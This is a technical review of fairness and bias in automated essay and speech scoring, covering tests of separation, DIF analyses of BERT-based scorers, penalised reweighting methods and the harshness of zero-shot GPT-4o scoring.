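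On Item 3, a four-point item, the gap between the same two groups as on Item 2 is 0.224 points, or 0.322 standard deviations of the machine scores. If the testing company rounded scores to whole points, a shift of that size would change roughly one score in five. Machine scores vary less than human ratings, so the gap would be nearer 0.24 standard deviations of the human ratings. That is still well above the limits of 0.10 or 0.15 that ETS's guide suggests might suit a matched comparison.

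### Words copied from the question

To find out where the gap on Item 3 came from, Johnson and McCaffrey ran the same regression on each letter pair, with the presence of the pair in place of the machine score. This is a form of differential feature functioning, but it matches on the true score and so avoids the problems of matching on the machine score or on a single rating. Since the machine score is a weighted sum of the features, the gaps add up exactly:

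gap in M = Σ (weight of feature × gap in feature).

Suppose a pair has a weight of 0.05 and, among answers of equal quality, appears in 60 percent of one group's answers and 40 percent of another's. The pair then contributes 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01 points to the gap.

The five letter pairs that most favoured Asian students over American Indian or Alaska Native students were "pr", "ua", "id", "tw" and "mo". Four of these occur in phrases from the question, which asked students to identify "two distinct sides" and say which was "more persuasive". Asian students were more likely to repeat the question's words.

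This explanation is plausible, but letter pairs are imprecise evidence because "id" is also in "idea" and "evidence", and "mo" is also in "most". Johnson and McCaffrey also picked these five out of hundreds of pairs because they had the largest effects. A better test would be to check whether whole words from the question show the same pattern.

Johnson and McCaffrey found a second cause in the number of different letter pairs in each answer. Asian students' answers averaged 127.4 pairs, and American Indian or Alaska Native students' answers averaged 82.2. The weights were somewhat more likely to be positive than negative, so an answer with more pairs tended to get a higher score, whatever the pairs were. They estimated the resulting advantage at about 0.07 points. Some of that may reflect better answers, because the averages cover all of each group's answers, not just equally good ones.

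The gap of 0.224 remains among answers that raters would score equally, so the extra credit does not reflect better quality on this item. Restating the question can help a reader follow an argument, and a longer answer may contain more reasons. But if raters thought either one improved an answer, the answer's true score already reflects that.

The argument is weaker if the true score on one item misses something that the whole test is meant to measure. A feature could then reflect real proficiency that the raters' scores left out. Johnson and McCaffrey leave the decision to subject experts, as with a question flagged for DIF. They say that differences between groups matter less if the features behind them measure something relevant. The feature "tw" seems unlikely to measure anything relevant.

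### Dropping the item or the features

The simplest remedy is to drop the question or have people score it. But a test with few written questions may need all of them, and human scoring may be too expensive.

A developer can instead remove the features that cause the bias. Bulut, Beiting-Parrish and colleagues (2024) list this as a possible correction in *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement*, a paper from an NCME interest group. The developer would identify the features with errors-in-variables regression, remove them, and repeat the process until the tests detect no bias. Johnson and McCaffrey warn that this could change what the program measures or ruin its accuracy. Bulut and colleagues also mention weighting features differently for each group, which is a worse idea. When Loukina and colleagues fitted a separate regression for each native language, the gap between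 equally rated speakers more than doubled.

*New Strategies for Addressing the Diversity–Validity Dilemma With Big Data* (Rottman, 2023) describes a more cautious removal rule from personnel selection, which drops a predictor only if it both widens group differences and makes predictions worse. The rule was tested on recorded video interviews and should do little harm to accuracy. But because it is meant to reduce raw differences between groups, it moves scores towards independence and could remove a difference that the groups' true scores justify.

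### Constraining or penalising the group effects

Johnson and McCaffrey propose keeping the features and changing their weights through constrained optimisation. The program still minimises its prediction error, but only among weights that make every estimated group effect zero. With seven groups, this adds six equations, each a simple sum because the gap in the machine score is the weighted sum of the gaps in the features.

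An invented example shows the effect such a constraint can have. A program scores essays using three features, which measure evidence, length and vocabulary. Two groups of equal size have mean true scores of +0.5 and −0.5, and the overall variance of true scores is 1. Each feature equals the true score plus an independent error with variance 0.6. Among equally good essays, the higher-scoring group also averages 0.4 more on length and 0.2 more on vocabulary.

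| Method | Weight on evidence | Weight on length | Weight on vocabulary | Gap at equal true scores | PRMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise error only | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| Penalty that halves the gap | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Constraint | 0.56 | −0.11 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Drop length and vocabulary | 0.63 | – | – | 0 | 0.63 |

The constraint works better than dropping both biased features, but only by giving length a negative weight. The program now takes points off for writing more, because that cancels the bias in vocabulary. Johnson and McCaffrey criticize their own methods for reweighting features this way, without regard to what the features mean. A teacher would struggle to explain such a score to a student.

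Halving the gap lowers PRMSE by 0.04, and removing all of it lowers PRMSE by 0.17. In a linear model like this one, the drop in PRMSE grows with the square of the amount removed, so halving the gap lowers PRMSE by only a quarter as much as removing it entirely. This is a good reason to reduce a bias without requiring that it reach zero.

The constraint sets the gap to zero only in the training sample. Some gap will usually reappear in a new sample, so the developer may have given something up for an exact zero that does not last. Johnson and McCaffrey advise checking the result on responses not used in training. Even a gap of zero would not guarantee separation, because errors that cancel out within a group would remain.

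Their alternative is to add a penalty for bias. For Item 3, they chose the weights that minimise

½ Σ (H − M)² + η Σ |weight| + λ Σ (group effect − average effect)².

The first sum runs over responses and measures prediction error. The second runs over features and is the ordinary lasso penalty, with η controlling its strength. The third runs over groups and penalizes bias, with λ controlling how heavily. Setting λ to zero gives the original program, and a very large λ comes close to enforcing the constraint.

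The third sum weights every group equally, regardless of size. This sensibly offsets the first sum, which large groups dominate. But small groups' effects are estimated least precisely, so some of what the penalty removes will be chance variation.

Johnson and McCaffrey tried nine values of λ, from 1 to 100 million. They summarised the bias in an index, roughly the typical size of a group effect in standard deviations. The index stayed at about 0.11 until λ reached 10,000, fell sharply between 10,000 and 1,000,000, and then levelled off near zero. λ has to be this large only because the first sum, which adds up errors over 16,200 responses, comes to thousands, while the squared group effects on Item 3 add up to about 0.05. These sums depend on the test, so a useful λ for one test is no guide to choosing λ for another.

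At a λ of 1,000,000, most of the bias was gone and PRMSE had fallen only slightly, from 0.622 for the original program to about 0.60. But the original program was already poor. Johnson and McCaffrey conclude that the best decision might be not to use automated scoring on this item, or to look for a program with different features. That seems right, because a PRMSE of 0.60 leaves 40 percent of the variance in true scores unexplained, and reweighting letter pairs is unlikely to change that much.

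### The penalised best linear predictor

An earlier method from ETS has a similar form but a different target. Some writing tests combine human ratings with computer-generated feature scores, and the best linear predictor is the weighted sum of these that comes closest to the true score on average. The relation between features and ratings can differ between groups, but a testing company normally has to score everybody by the same rule. In *Penalized Best Linear Prediction of True Test Scores*, Yao, Haberman and Zhang (2019) therefore minimise the mean squared error plus a penalty based on the groups' squared biases.

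A companion report, *Prediction of Writing True Scores in Automated Scoring of Essays* (2019), covers the writing sections of the TOEFL, the GRE and the Praxis Core, a test for future teachers. On these tests, machine features improved the prediction of true scores, and the penalty reduced differences between groups. *Application of Best Linear Prediction and Penalized Best Linear Prediction* (Haberman, 2020) examines what ETS would have to consider before using either predictor in its testing programmes.

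Bulut and colleagues describe the penalised predictor as a way to reduce differences between groups' mean human and machine scores. If so, it targets a small SMD rather than separation, and the two aims can conflict. In the previous section's example, a penalty on mean differences would leave scorer A alone and change scorer B, which satisfied separation. Johnson and McCaffrey's penalty would do the reverse, so a developer who adds a fairness penalty has to specify which kind. The conflict is milder when human ratings form part of the score, because they make it more accurate.

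### Who pays for the correction

Johnson and McCaffrey raise the objection that these methods penalise one group to support another. The group effects average zero across all students, so raising some groups' scores means lowering others'. Removing the effects on Item 3 would lower Asian students' scores by about 0.11 points on average and white students' scores by about 0.04. If those points came from copying the question, the students would lose only credit that raters would not have given them.

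The objection is stronger when the program is compared with human scoring. Like scorer B, an imperfect program that satisfies separation pulls every group's mean towards the overall mean. With a PRMSE of 0.60, a group whose true scores average half a point above the overall mean would score about 0.20 points lower on average from the program than from human raters, and its students could reasonably object.

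The correction can also harm groups that nobody checked. Johnson and McCaffrey give the example of a correction that removes differences between language groups but creates differences between boys and girls. This could happen with the three-feature program, because after the constraint it subtracts points for length. In Litman and colleagues' study, boys wrote shorter essays than girls. If girls' essays were longer than boys' essays of the same quality, girls would now lose points for the extra length. Developers could add gender to the list of groups, then family income, then combinations of all three, but each addition restricts the weights further and leaves fewer students in each group.

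### Whether accuracy has to suffer

Johnson and McCaffrey expect any constraint or penalty to reduce accuracy somewhat. For a fixed set of features this is true almost by definition, because if the original weights minimise the error, no other weights can do better on the same data. A developer who changes the features or the training data may be able to avoid the loss.

Better programs seem to have smaller gaps. Bulut and colleagues report results for eight questions from the NAEP reading competition, averaged over the competing teams. On the three questions with the highest agreement between machine and human scores (a QWK of 0.87 or more), the mean SMD for English learners was 0.08 or 0.09. On four of the other five, it was between 0.12 and 0.19. In a later competition on mathematics answers, the top three teams had an average QWK above 0.93 and showed no bias in any major demographic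 group. Eight questions is a small sample, and the SMD is a poor test of separation, but the pattern fits the algebra, which predicts that a program has less room for bias of either kind when it leaves less variance unexplained.

Fan and Yun (2026) go further in *Mitigating Bias in Automated Essay Scoring for ESL Learners via Contrastive Learning* and conclude that the trade-off is not inherent. The matched-pair training described earlier cut the gap for strong second-language writers by 40 percent and raised QWK from 0.728 to 0.756. Adversarial debiasing, which trains the network to remove information about the writer's group, cut the gap by 31 percent but lowered QWK to 0.701.

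The comparison is encouraging but does not isolate the effect of fairness. The matched-pair network had an extra stage of training that the original lacked, and a similar method without matched pairs also raised QWK, to 0.739. When Fan and Yun pushed the matched pairs' representations together more strongly, QWK fell to 0.718 and the gap did not shrink further. The original network was probably performing below its potential, which left room to improve both QWK and the gap.

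Another approach is to add the kind of response missing from the training data. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE the Gap*, studied short answers to five questions on California's science test for eighth-graders. Fewer than 1 percent of the responses were top-scoring answers by English learners, so a scoring program had few examples of them to learn from. Wang and colleagues had a language model rewrite the content of other students' top-scoring answers in the style of English learners, then added 20 of these synthetic answers to a training set of roughly 1,400.

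Without the synthetic answers, the gap in mean scores between English learners and other students was 0.003 to 0.028 points wider in the program's scores than in the human scores, on a scale from 0 to 2. With them, this excess shrank on four questions, in one case from 0.028 to 0.008. On the fifth, it went from +0.003 to −0.004, which is no improvement. QWK changed by less than 0.003 on every question.

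These figures are averages, and individual training runs varied a good deal. On the question with the most striking result, where the excess fell from 0.013 to 0.001, its standard deviation over ten runs was 0.017, so a company that trained the program once could easily get a larger excess than it started with. Wang and colleagues measured the excess as a difference in means and did not test separation. Their method assumes that a student's knowledge can be isolated from the language used to express it. This is reasonable for a science question, but they acknowledge that it may fail where language is part of what the test measures, as it is in most essay tests.

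## DIF analyses of neural scorers and of the human ratings behind them, 2022 to 2024

Tests of separation cannot detect a bias that all the raters share, because the true score T includes it. On a test with several sections, analysts can avoid this problem by matching students on sections that do not involve those ratings. Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles did this with a US school test of English. They found a moderate gap between language groups in the human ratings of older students' speech, and a very slightly larger one in the machine scores.

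### A bias that every rater shares

Suppose Q is the score a response deserves under the rubric, and every rater scores group B's responses 0.3 points below it. T then equals Q for group A and Q − 0.3 for group B. The table shows how three programs would look to an analyst who matches on T and to one who could somehow match on Q.

| Program | Group B's gap at equal T | Group B's gap at equal Q |
|---|---|---|
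| Copies the raters | 0 | −0.30 |
| Removes half of the raters' bias | +0.15 | −0.15 |
| Follows the rubric exactly | +0.30 | 0 |

A test of separation passes the program that copies the raters and flags the program that follows the rubric. Collecting more responses or correcting for rating error would not change either result.

A shared bias of this kind can arise even if only some raters are prejudiced. *Mitigating Gender and L1 Biases in Automated English Speaking Assessment* (Kwako, 2023) cites a study by Paula Winke, Susan Gass and Carol Myford in which raters were more lenient towards speakers who shared their language background. Suppose this leniency adds 0.2 points to a rating, and that 30 percent of a company's raters share a background with Spanish speakers but only 1 percent share one with Vietnamese speakers. The average rating then rises by 0.06 points for Spanish speakers and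 by 0.002 for Vietnamese speakers. Assigning responses to raters at random does not remove this difference, because it comes from the makeup of the rater pool.

### Running the analysis twice

The remedy is to run the same DIF analysis on the human ratings and the machine scores, matching students on their scores from other parts of the test. A gap that appears in both must come from the item, the raters or the students' skills, and any difference between the two gaps comes from the scoring program.

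Kwako, Wan and colleagues (2022), in *Using Item Response Theory to Measure Gender and Racial Bias*, tried this on one short speaking item from ELPA21, an English test shared by seven US state education agencies. They analysed 9,505 answers from children in grades 2 and 3. Raters had scored each answer 0, 1 or 2, and half of the answers lasted less than five seconds. Google's speech-to-text service transcribed the recordings, and BERT predicted the rating from the transcript. BERT is an early language model, released in 2018, that learned English by guessing missing words in a large body of text. Developers can train it further for a specific task, such as scoring.

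The DIF test came from item response theory, which fits a curve relating proficiency to the score on an item. The test checks whether the groups' curves differ in how hard it is to reach each score or in how sharply the item distinguishes strong students from weak ones. Fourteen tests compared girls with boys, and students from six home-language groups with students who spoke Spanish at home. None found a significant difference in the machine scores, and the human ratings showed no significant differences either.

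One of these results was close to the threshold for DIF. For Vietnamese speakers, the difference in difficulty had a p-value of 0.0025, and the correction for multiple tests required a value below 0.0018. At the usual 5 percent level, the corrected threshold would have been 0.0036, and the item would have shown DIF. The analysis also left out 642 answers with blank transcripts. Some of those recordings were silent, but in others Google had failed to detect speech, for instance because a child whispered. A scoring system in real use would have to handle those children's answers, and the pilot would not show any bias in how it did so.

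Kwako and colleagues did not generalize from a single item. Based on research on unconscious bias, they expected more DIF in longer answers and among older students, whose accents might be more noticeable.

### Fifteen thousand students and six speaking items

The larger study, *Does BERT Exacerbate Gender or L1 Biases in Automated English Speaking Assessment?* (Kwako, Wan and colleagues, 2023), covered students who took ELPA21 in the 2020–2021 school year, 8,377 in grades 2 and 3 and 6,623 in grades 9 to 12. Spanish speakers make up 83 percent of the students who take the test, so they served as the reference group. The sample contained a random selection of them and all eligible students from nine smaller groups: speakers of Marshallese, Russian, Vietnamese, Arabic, Mandarin, Hindi, Mayan languages, Persian and Swahili. Four of these groups combine related languages. The Swahili group,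 for example, includes speakers of Nuer and Dinka.

Each age group answered one short, one medium and one long speaking item. Average answer length per item ranged from 6 to 51 words for the younger students and from 12 to 65 for the older ones. Human raters scored every answer. Amazon's software transcribed the recordings, and a separate BERT model for each item was trained on half of the transcripts to predict the human ratings and tested on the other half.

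Kwako and colleagues combined students' listening, reading and writing results into one measure of proficiency, divided it into ten levels and matched students by level. They left out speaking so that bias in the speaking scores could not affect the matching. They then calculated the matched mean difference, z, between each language group and Spanish speakers, and averaged the nine absolute values to summarise DIF by first language.

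For the older students, this average was 0.196 in the human ratings of all three items together (95 percent confidence interval 0.170 to 0.222), which is moderate DIF on the usual scale. Sampling error alone would make an average of absolute values greater than zero, but with groups of this size it would be well below 0.196. The average was 0.025 higher in BERT's scores (interval 0.011 to 0.039). DIF by first language was weak among the younger students, and DIF by gender was weak or absent at both ages. BERT did not significantly increase DIF in any of these cases.

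An average of absolute gaps can hide a change in a gap's direction, so the results for each group matter too. These were very similar for human and machine scores, and BERT did not significantly change the gap for any single language. In this study, BERT slightly widened the gaps overall, but the results do not show which language groups were affected.

The direction of the gaps changed with age. In grades 2 and 3, speakers of Marshallese and Mayan languages scored lower on the speaking items than Spanish speakers with the same proficiency on the rest of the test. In grades 9 to 12, nearly every group scored higher than matched Spanish speakers. Spanish speakers, the group at a disadvantage in these later grades, are more than four-fifths of the students who take the test, whereas DIF analyses are usually used to detect harm to a minority.

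Longer items generally had more DIF. The table shows how much z differed between items in the human ratings, with a dash where the difference was not significant.

| Comparison | First language, grades 2–3 | First language, grades 9–12 | Gender, grades 2–3 | Gender, grades 9–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium item minus short | 0.046 | 0.087 | – | 0.065 |
| Long item minus short | 0.053 | 0.184 | – | 0.078 |
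| Long item minus medium | – | 0.097 | – | – |

DIF by first language was also greater for the older students, by 0.145 on the long item, but the two ages did not differ significantly on the short one. BERT's scores showed the same patterns and did not strengthen them. Both predictions from the pilot were right, but item length may not be the reason. There was only one item of each length at each age, and Kwako mentions that the long items were about science and the older students' medium item required some quantitative reasoning. Students who had learned more science elsewhere could do better on the long item for that reason alone.

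### Does BERT add bias or remove noise?

On the older students' long item, BERT agreed with a human rater more closely than two human raters agreed with each other. This was also the only item on which BERT significantly increased DIF, by 0.032. Kwako found this surprising because a more accurate program might be expected to be less biased.

Part of the increase may come from the way z works. Dividing the gap by the standard deviation of the scores makes z smaller when the scores contain more random error. Suppose a program satisfies separation and its scores follow a straight line against true scores. Human and machine scores then reflect the same gap in true scores, and

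z for machine scores / z for human ratings = corr(M,T) / corr(H,T).

The right-hand side equals the correlation between machine and rater divided by the correlation between two raters, so an analyst can calculate it. These are the figures for grades 9 to 12:

| Item | Two raters | Rater and BERT | Expected ratio of z values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.920 | 0.895 | 0.97 |
| Medium | 0.911 | 0.910 | 1.00 |
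| Long | 0.841 | 0.885 | 1.05 |

Even a fair program with these correlations would show about 5 percent more DIF than the raters on the long item. If the human ratings had a z of 0.3 on that item, the increase would be 0.015, about half of BERT's increase and inside the confidence interval of 0.010 to 0.055. The calculation explains less of the increase over all three items, because it predicts none on the short and medium ones. BERT may well have added a little bias, but probably less than the raw difference.

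### Accents, transcripts and wording

The gap in the human ratings is much larger than anything BERT added, and the raters' reaction to accents is an obvious possible cause. The machine scores provide some evidence, because BERT received only the words. Suppose raters took 0.3 points off for an accent, and the group with that accent gave 6 percent of the answers BERT learned from. If nothing in the transcripts revealed the group, BERT would learn to take 0.06 × 0.3 = 0.018 points off everybody, and the group's gap would almost vanish from the machine scores. The actual gap between language groups did not shrink in the machine scores. Kwako and colleagues conclude that students who said the same words did not, on average, get different ratings because of their gender or first language.

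This argument fails if accents affect the transcripts, for instance if the software gets words wrong and BERT learns that garbled answers get low ratings. In a sample of 1,000 students, Kwako found that Amazon's software got 26.3 percent of words wrong for older Vietnamese speakers and 9.1 percent for older Arabic speakers, compared with 16.5 percent for all the older students. But Vietnamese speakers got higher human and machine scores than matched Spanish speakers, so poor transcription does not seem to have disadvantaged them.

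Raters could still have a subtler bias toward the wording one group tends to use. In Kwako's example, one group tends to say "she put on her shoes" and another "she was putting on her shoes". If raters preferred one wording without good reason, BERT would learn the preference and reproduce the resulting score gap. Finding this bias would require comparing the wording of answers that deserve the same score, and some of the language groups are too small for that.

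### When the gap may be a real difference in skill

Matching on the rest of the test can reveal a shared rater bias, but it can also mistake a real difference for one. The matched gap in machine scores has at least four possible parts:

gap in M = difference in speaking skill + effect of the item's topic + rater bias + bias added by the program.

Comparing human and machine scores isolates the last part but leaves the others mixed together. Students with the same results in listening, reading and writing may not speak English equally well, which is why the test has a speaking section. Kwako lists several reasons why language groups might differ in this way, including students' age on arrival in the United States, opportunities to talk with English speakers, and differences between school systems. Weaker students may also be able to guess some reading and listening answers but not spoken ones.

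The matching items could be the cause instead. Kwako notes that words resembling those in a student's first language make vocabulary tests easier. Spanish shares many Latin-based words with English, especially the academic words common in secondary school. If these words help Spanish speakers more in reading than in conversation, those students will speak less well than others with the same reading score, as the older Spanish speakers did. Nobody has tested this explanation on ELPA21.

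Error in the matching score makes a group with a lower average appear to do worse than it should, which can explain some of the results but not others. In grades 2 and 3, speakers of Mayan languages averaged about 0.8 standard deviations below Spanish speakers. With a reliability of 0.9, matching error could create a false gap of up to 0.08 against them. Marshallese speakers averaged about the same as Spanish speakers, so matching error cannot explain their gap. It also cannot explain why older speakers of Arabic, Marshallese, Persian and Swahili did better than matched Spanish speakers, since those groups had lower averages and the error would make them appear to do worse.

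A difference in skill explains the pattern by item length at least as well as rater bias does, because a fluent speaker has less chance to stand out in a one-sentence answer than in a minute of speech. The human ratings therefore show that groups with equal results elsewhere differ in speaking, but not that the raters were unfair.

### Two attempts to reduce the gap

One of the two methods Kwako tried for reducing DIF in the machine scores was adversarial training, which penalised BERT for carrying information about gender or first language. It made no significant difference. BERT carried little of this information to begin with. It predicted students' gender from the transcripts little better than chance, and it labelled nearly everyone a Spanish speaker. The language result is weaker evidence than it appears, because half of the students did speak Spanish and a model can score well by always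 predicting the largest group. Kwako also did not check whether BERT could identify first language among equally proficient students, which is the comparison that matters for DIF.

The other method, shrinkage, averages the machine score with the speaking score that a student's listening, reading and writing results would predict:

new score = (1 − w) × machine score + w × predicted score.

Matched students have nearly the same predicted score, so giving that score a weight of w shrinks a gap in points between them to roughly 1 − w of its original size. Kwako tried weights of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent, and DIF fell with each increase until it disappeared.

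The more weight shrinkage gives to a student's other results, the less the score measures speaking. With a weight of 50 percent, a student who speaks at level 5 but whose other results predict a 3 gets a 4. At 100 percent, the student would get a 3 even without saying anything. Kwako suggests using shrinkage only on items with moderate or strong DIF, but warns that those may be the items that measure speaking best. The method makes sense if the cause of the gap has nothing to do with speaking, but if the cause is speaking skill, shrinkage lowers the scores of the better speakers.

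### Fair on the whole test but not on one item

A program that fails separation and sufficiency on a single essay can still be fair for the test as a whole. Johnson and McCaffrey illustrate this with a diagram in which group membership affects proficiency, and proficiency affects both an essay's true score and the features the program measures. The diagram has no arrow directly from group membership to the true score or the program's score.

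To put numbers on it, let two groups have average proficiencies of +0.5 and −0.5, with a variance of 0.75 within each. The raters judge how well a particular essay argues, and the program measures habits such as grammar and vocabulary. Both reflect proficiency, but each also has its own variation:

T = θ + d

M = θ + e,

where d and e are independent of each other and of group, and each has a variance of 0.25. At equal proficiency, the groups have the same average machine score, so the scores show no DIF. At equal true scores, however,

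mean of M at a given T = 0.75T + 0.25 × group mean,

and the higher-scoring group gets 0.25 points more for an equally good essay. The same calculation the other way round gives a gap of 0.25 in true scores at equal machine scores, so sufficiency fails too.

The reason is that an average essay from the higher-scoring group is more often the work of a good writer on a bad day, and the program gives some credit for the writer's general habits. Over a test of ten such essays, good and bad days average out, and the gap in average machine scores between students from the two groups with the same average true score falls from 0.25 to 0.03. On a test with only one essay, a student from the lower-scoring group who writes an unusually good essay gets too little credit. The defence is therefore much stronger for a long test than for a single essay.

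This may bear on the third reading item in Johnson and McCaffrey's own study, where Asian and white students gained from machine scoring and Black, Hispanic and American Indian students lost. A program of this kind would produce the same pattern if Asian and white students also had higher average reading proficiency. The credit for copying words from the question suggests a less benign explanation. A DIF analysis that matched students on the rest of the reading test would help to decide between the two explanations.

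Johnson and McCaffrey also write that separation on every item is enough to make the whole test fair. That holds only if the true scores measure proficiency fairly, which they don't if the raters are biased or one group knows the topics better.

### Differential algorithmic functioning

DIF methods can also check decisions that have nothing to do with test items. Suk and Han (2023), in *A Psychometric Framework for Evaluating Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, define differential algorithmic functioning, or DAF, with three variables: a yes-or-no decision D, a group G, and a "fair attribute" W, which holds whatever may properly influence the decision. An algorithm has DAF if

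P(D = 1 | W, focal group) ≠ P(D = 1 | W, reference group).

Their example is an algorithm that helps teachers decide whether a child should repeat kindergarten. Schools usually consider this when a child has made too little academic progress or seems immature for their age. If more children in one group fit this description, the algorithm may recommend repeating the year more often for that group without having DAF.

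Like DIF, DAF can be uniform or non-uniform. Suppose the algorithm recommends repeating the year for 40 percent of both Black and white children with low achievement, but for 10 percent of Black children and 5 percent of white children with middling achievement. The odds ratio is 1 at the low level and 2.1 at the middle level, so the DAF is non-uniform. Suk and Han adapt the Mantel-Haenszel test and logistic regression to detect DAF, using W in place of the total test score. They also adapt a newer method that predicts each decision from W alone and compares the groups' prediction errors. A difference in average error indicates uniform DAF, and a difference in average squared error indicates non-uniform DAF.

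The definition is the same as conditional statistical parity, which computer scientists already had, if both use the same legitimate factors. DAF adds the distinction between the two patterns and a set of well-tried statistical tests. Separation would instead compare children with the same actual outcome, meaning whether their school made them repeat the year. If teachers had held back too many Black children, an algorithm could copy their decisions and still satisfy separation. Matching on achievement avoids relying on the teachers' decisions, just as matching on listening, reading and writing avoids relying on the speaking raters.

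This approach makes the conclusion depend on W, the matching variable. If the achievement test used as W is biased, matching on it hides the bias, and if W leaves out something relevant, a justified difference looks like discrimination. For an essay test with a pass mark, D could be passing. Using T as W would then check separation for that decision, and using θ would check for DIF. The statistics are the same in both cases, so an analyst has to defend the choice of W on other grounds.

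*Evaluating Intersectional Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making Using Intersectional Differential Algorithmic Functioning* (Suk and Han, 2024) extends differential algorithmic functioning (DAF) to combinations of characteristics, such as race and gender. *Examining the Algorithmic Fairness in Predicting High School Dropouts* uses a national dataset to apply DAF to several models that predict which students will drop out. Each model was biased over a different range of cut-offs, and the study recommends that developers publish the range in which their model is free of bias. A university that sets its own pass mark on a machine-scored test would need the same information.

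### Searching for groups nobody chose in advance

In all of these methods the analyst picks the groups beforehand. *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) adapts a technique for finding DIF in unspecified groups to search for groups in which a model's errors differ. One of its intended uses is essay scoring. The analyst supplies whatever is known about the writers, including continuous variables such as age. To test age, the better of FairTree's two versions sorts the essays by the writer's age, from youngest to oldest, subtracts the overall average error from each error M − H, and keeps a running total of the results. If errors are unrelated to age, the total stays close to zero. If the program scores younger writers too low, the total falls and then recovers. FairTree divides the sample at the lowest point and searches each part again.

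A second running total, of squared errors, detects groups that the program scores less consistently. For example, the program may be right on average for non-native speakers but score some of them far too high and others far too low.

In simulations with 500 essays and a bias of 0.2 points against half of the writers, this version detected the bias 94 percent of the time, and it raised a false alarm in 3 percent of samples without bias. It also found a penalty that applied only to boys writing on one topic, which separate checks of gender and topic could easily miss. When the topic caused the bias and boys tended to choose that topic, it identified the topic without also flagging gender in only 66 percent of samples.

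FairTree does not match essays on quality, so, like the SMD, it can flag a program that pulls every score towards the middle, even if the program treats equally good essays alike. Rater error causes a similar problem for the second running total, because each error M − H includes the rater's error as well as the program's. If raters disagree more about one group's essays, the program will appear less consistent for that group.

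## Language models as scorers, 2024 to 2026

Nearly all the scoring programs described so far were trained on human ratings, which keeps their average score close to the raters' average. A general language model such as GPT-4o can score an essay from a written rubric without that training, but its scores are then not calibrated to human ratings. It may score everybody lower than human raters do, or rarely give the top score, so that every group fails the SMD check. Anyone using such a model has to check whether its scores are too low by a similar amount for all groups or by more for one group.

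### Harshness that every group shares

Suppose a model scores every essay 0.9 points below its true score. If human ratings have a standard deviation of 1, every group has an SMD of −0.9, nine times the usual limit. The model still satisfies separation, because equally good essays get the same score whoever wrote them. Adding 0.9 to every score would correct the error. Separation and sufficiency cannot detect this harshness because both compare groups with each other, and the shift is the same for every group.

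The harshness usually varies with the quality of the essay. In the next example, a model uses a narrower range of scores than the raters do and treats the two groups identically.

| True score | Machine score, both groups | Points lost | Share of group A's essays | Share of group B's essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 10% | 50% |
| 4 | 3.1 | 0.9 | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | 3.8 | 1.2 | 40% | 15% |
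| 6 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 20% | 5% |

The model scores group A an average of 1.11 points below its human average and group B 0.83 points below. Group A, the stronger group, loses more only because it wrote more of the essays that the model scores most harshly. Adding 0.9 to every score would leave group A 0.21 points below its human average and group B 0.08 above, so group A would still fail the SMD check. A company could remove the difference here by stretching the scores as well as shifting them. But if the model gave the same score to essays that humans scored 5 and 6, no adjustment to the scores could separate them.

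Real models are harsh in this uneven way. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) tested five open-weight language models on three sets of essays, without training them on any ratings. The best of the five, Llama 3.1 70B, averaged 0.39 points below the human score on a six-point scale when the prompt only named the scale, and 0.05 below when the prompt included the full rubric. GPT-OSS 120B averaged 1.47 points below the human score with the short prompt and 0.68 below with the full rubric. In nearly all cases, Llama's scores also varied less than the human ones. With the short prompt, their standard deviation was 0.72, compared with 1.01 for the human scores.

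The harshness also varied by trait. On essays by English learners, which human raters had scored from 1 to 5 on six traits, Llama's scores averaged 0.12 points below the raters' for cohesion, 1.04 below for grammar and 1.05 below for conventions such as spelling and punctuation. Kucia and colleagues suggest that human raters forgive such errors as long as the message is clear. A uniform offset lowers all totals equally and creates no gap between groups. But if the model's deduction grows faster with the number of errors than the raters' does, writers with good arguments and poor grammar will lose most, and many of them will be second-language writers.

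Kucia and colleagues compare overall averages and have no data on groups, so they test none of the fairness criteria. They recommend estimating the offset from a small set of human-rated essays and removing it. On the learners' essays, five rated essays were usually enough to detect the offset. Detecting a difference between groups takes far more data. If the model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.7, detecting a 0.2-point difference between two groups even half the time takes about 94 essays from each group.

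### GPT-4o and Asian American students

Matthew Johnson, who developed the tests of separation with McCaffrey, and Mo Zhang, both of ETS, had GPT-4o score 13,121 argumentative essays by American students in grades 8 to 12. Expert raters had already scored the essays from 1 to 6. GPT-4o received the same scoring guide but no scored examples, which is called zero-shot scoring. The study was published in *Scientific Reports* as *Examining the Responsible Use of Zero-Shot AI Approaches to Scoring Essays* (Johnson and Zhang, 2024). The numbers below come from a June 2024 draft, from which The Hechinger Report, an education news site, had obtained the main figures.

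GPT-4o's scores averaged 2.8 and the human raters' scores averaged 3.7. Asian American students averaged 3.2 from GPT-4o and 4.3 from the raters, a loss of about 1.1 points. The loss was about 0.9 for White, Black and Hispanic students. All four groups fail the SMD check by a wide margin. The standard deviation on a six-point scale cannot exceed 2.5, so a loss of 0.9 gives an SMD of −0.36 or lower. Johnson and Zhang wrote in the draft that the extra loss for Asian Americans did not seem fair and was too large to ignore.

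These are differences between unmatched averages, so they do not test separation. The draft's table also had a column that adjusted the differences for randomness in human ratings. Unmatched averages would not need this adjustment, because rater errors average out in large groups. The column may therefore come from a comparison of essays of similar quality, although its caption does not list a matching variable.

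Asian American students were the strongest writers in the sample, and GPT-4o was particularly sparing at the top of the scale. The raters gave 732 essays a 6, and GPT-4o gave three. It also gave a 3 to 1,221 essays that the raters had scored 5. Common harshness could therefore explain the whole of the extra loss. The raters put Asian Americans 0.6 points above the overall average and GPT-4o put them 0.4 above. If GPT-4o's scores rose by two-thirds of a point for each point of true quality, whatever the student's group, the Asian American average would be

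2.8 + (2/3) × (4.3 − 3.7) = 3.2,

which is what GPT-4o gave them.

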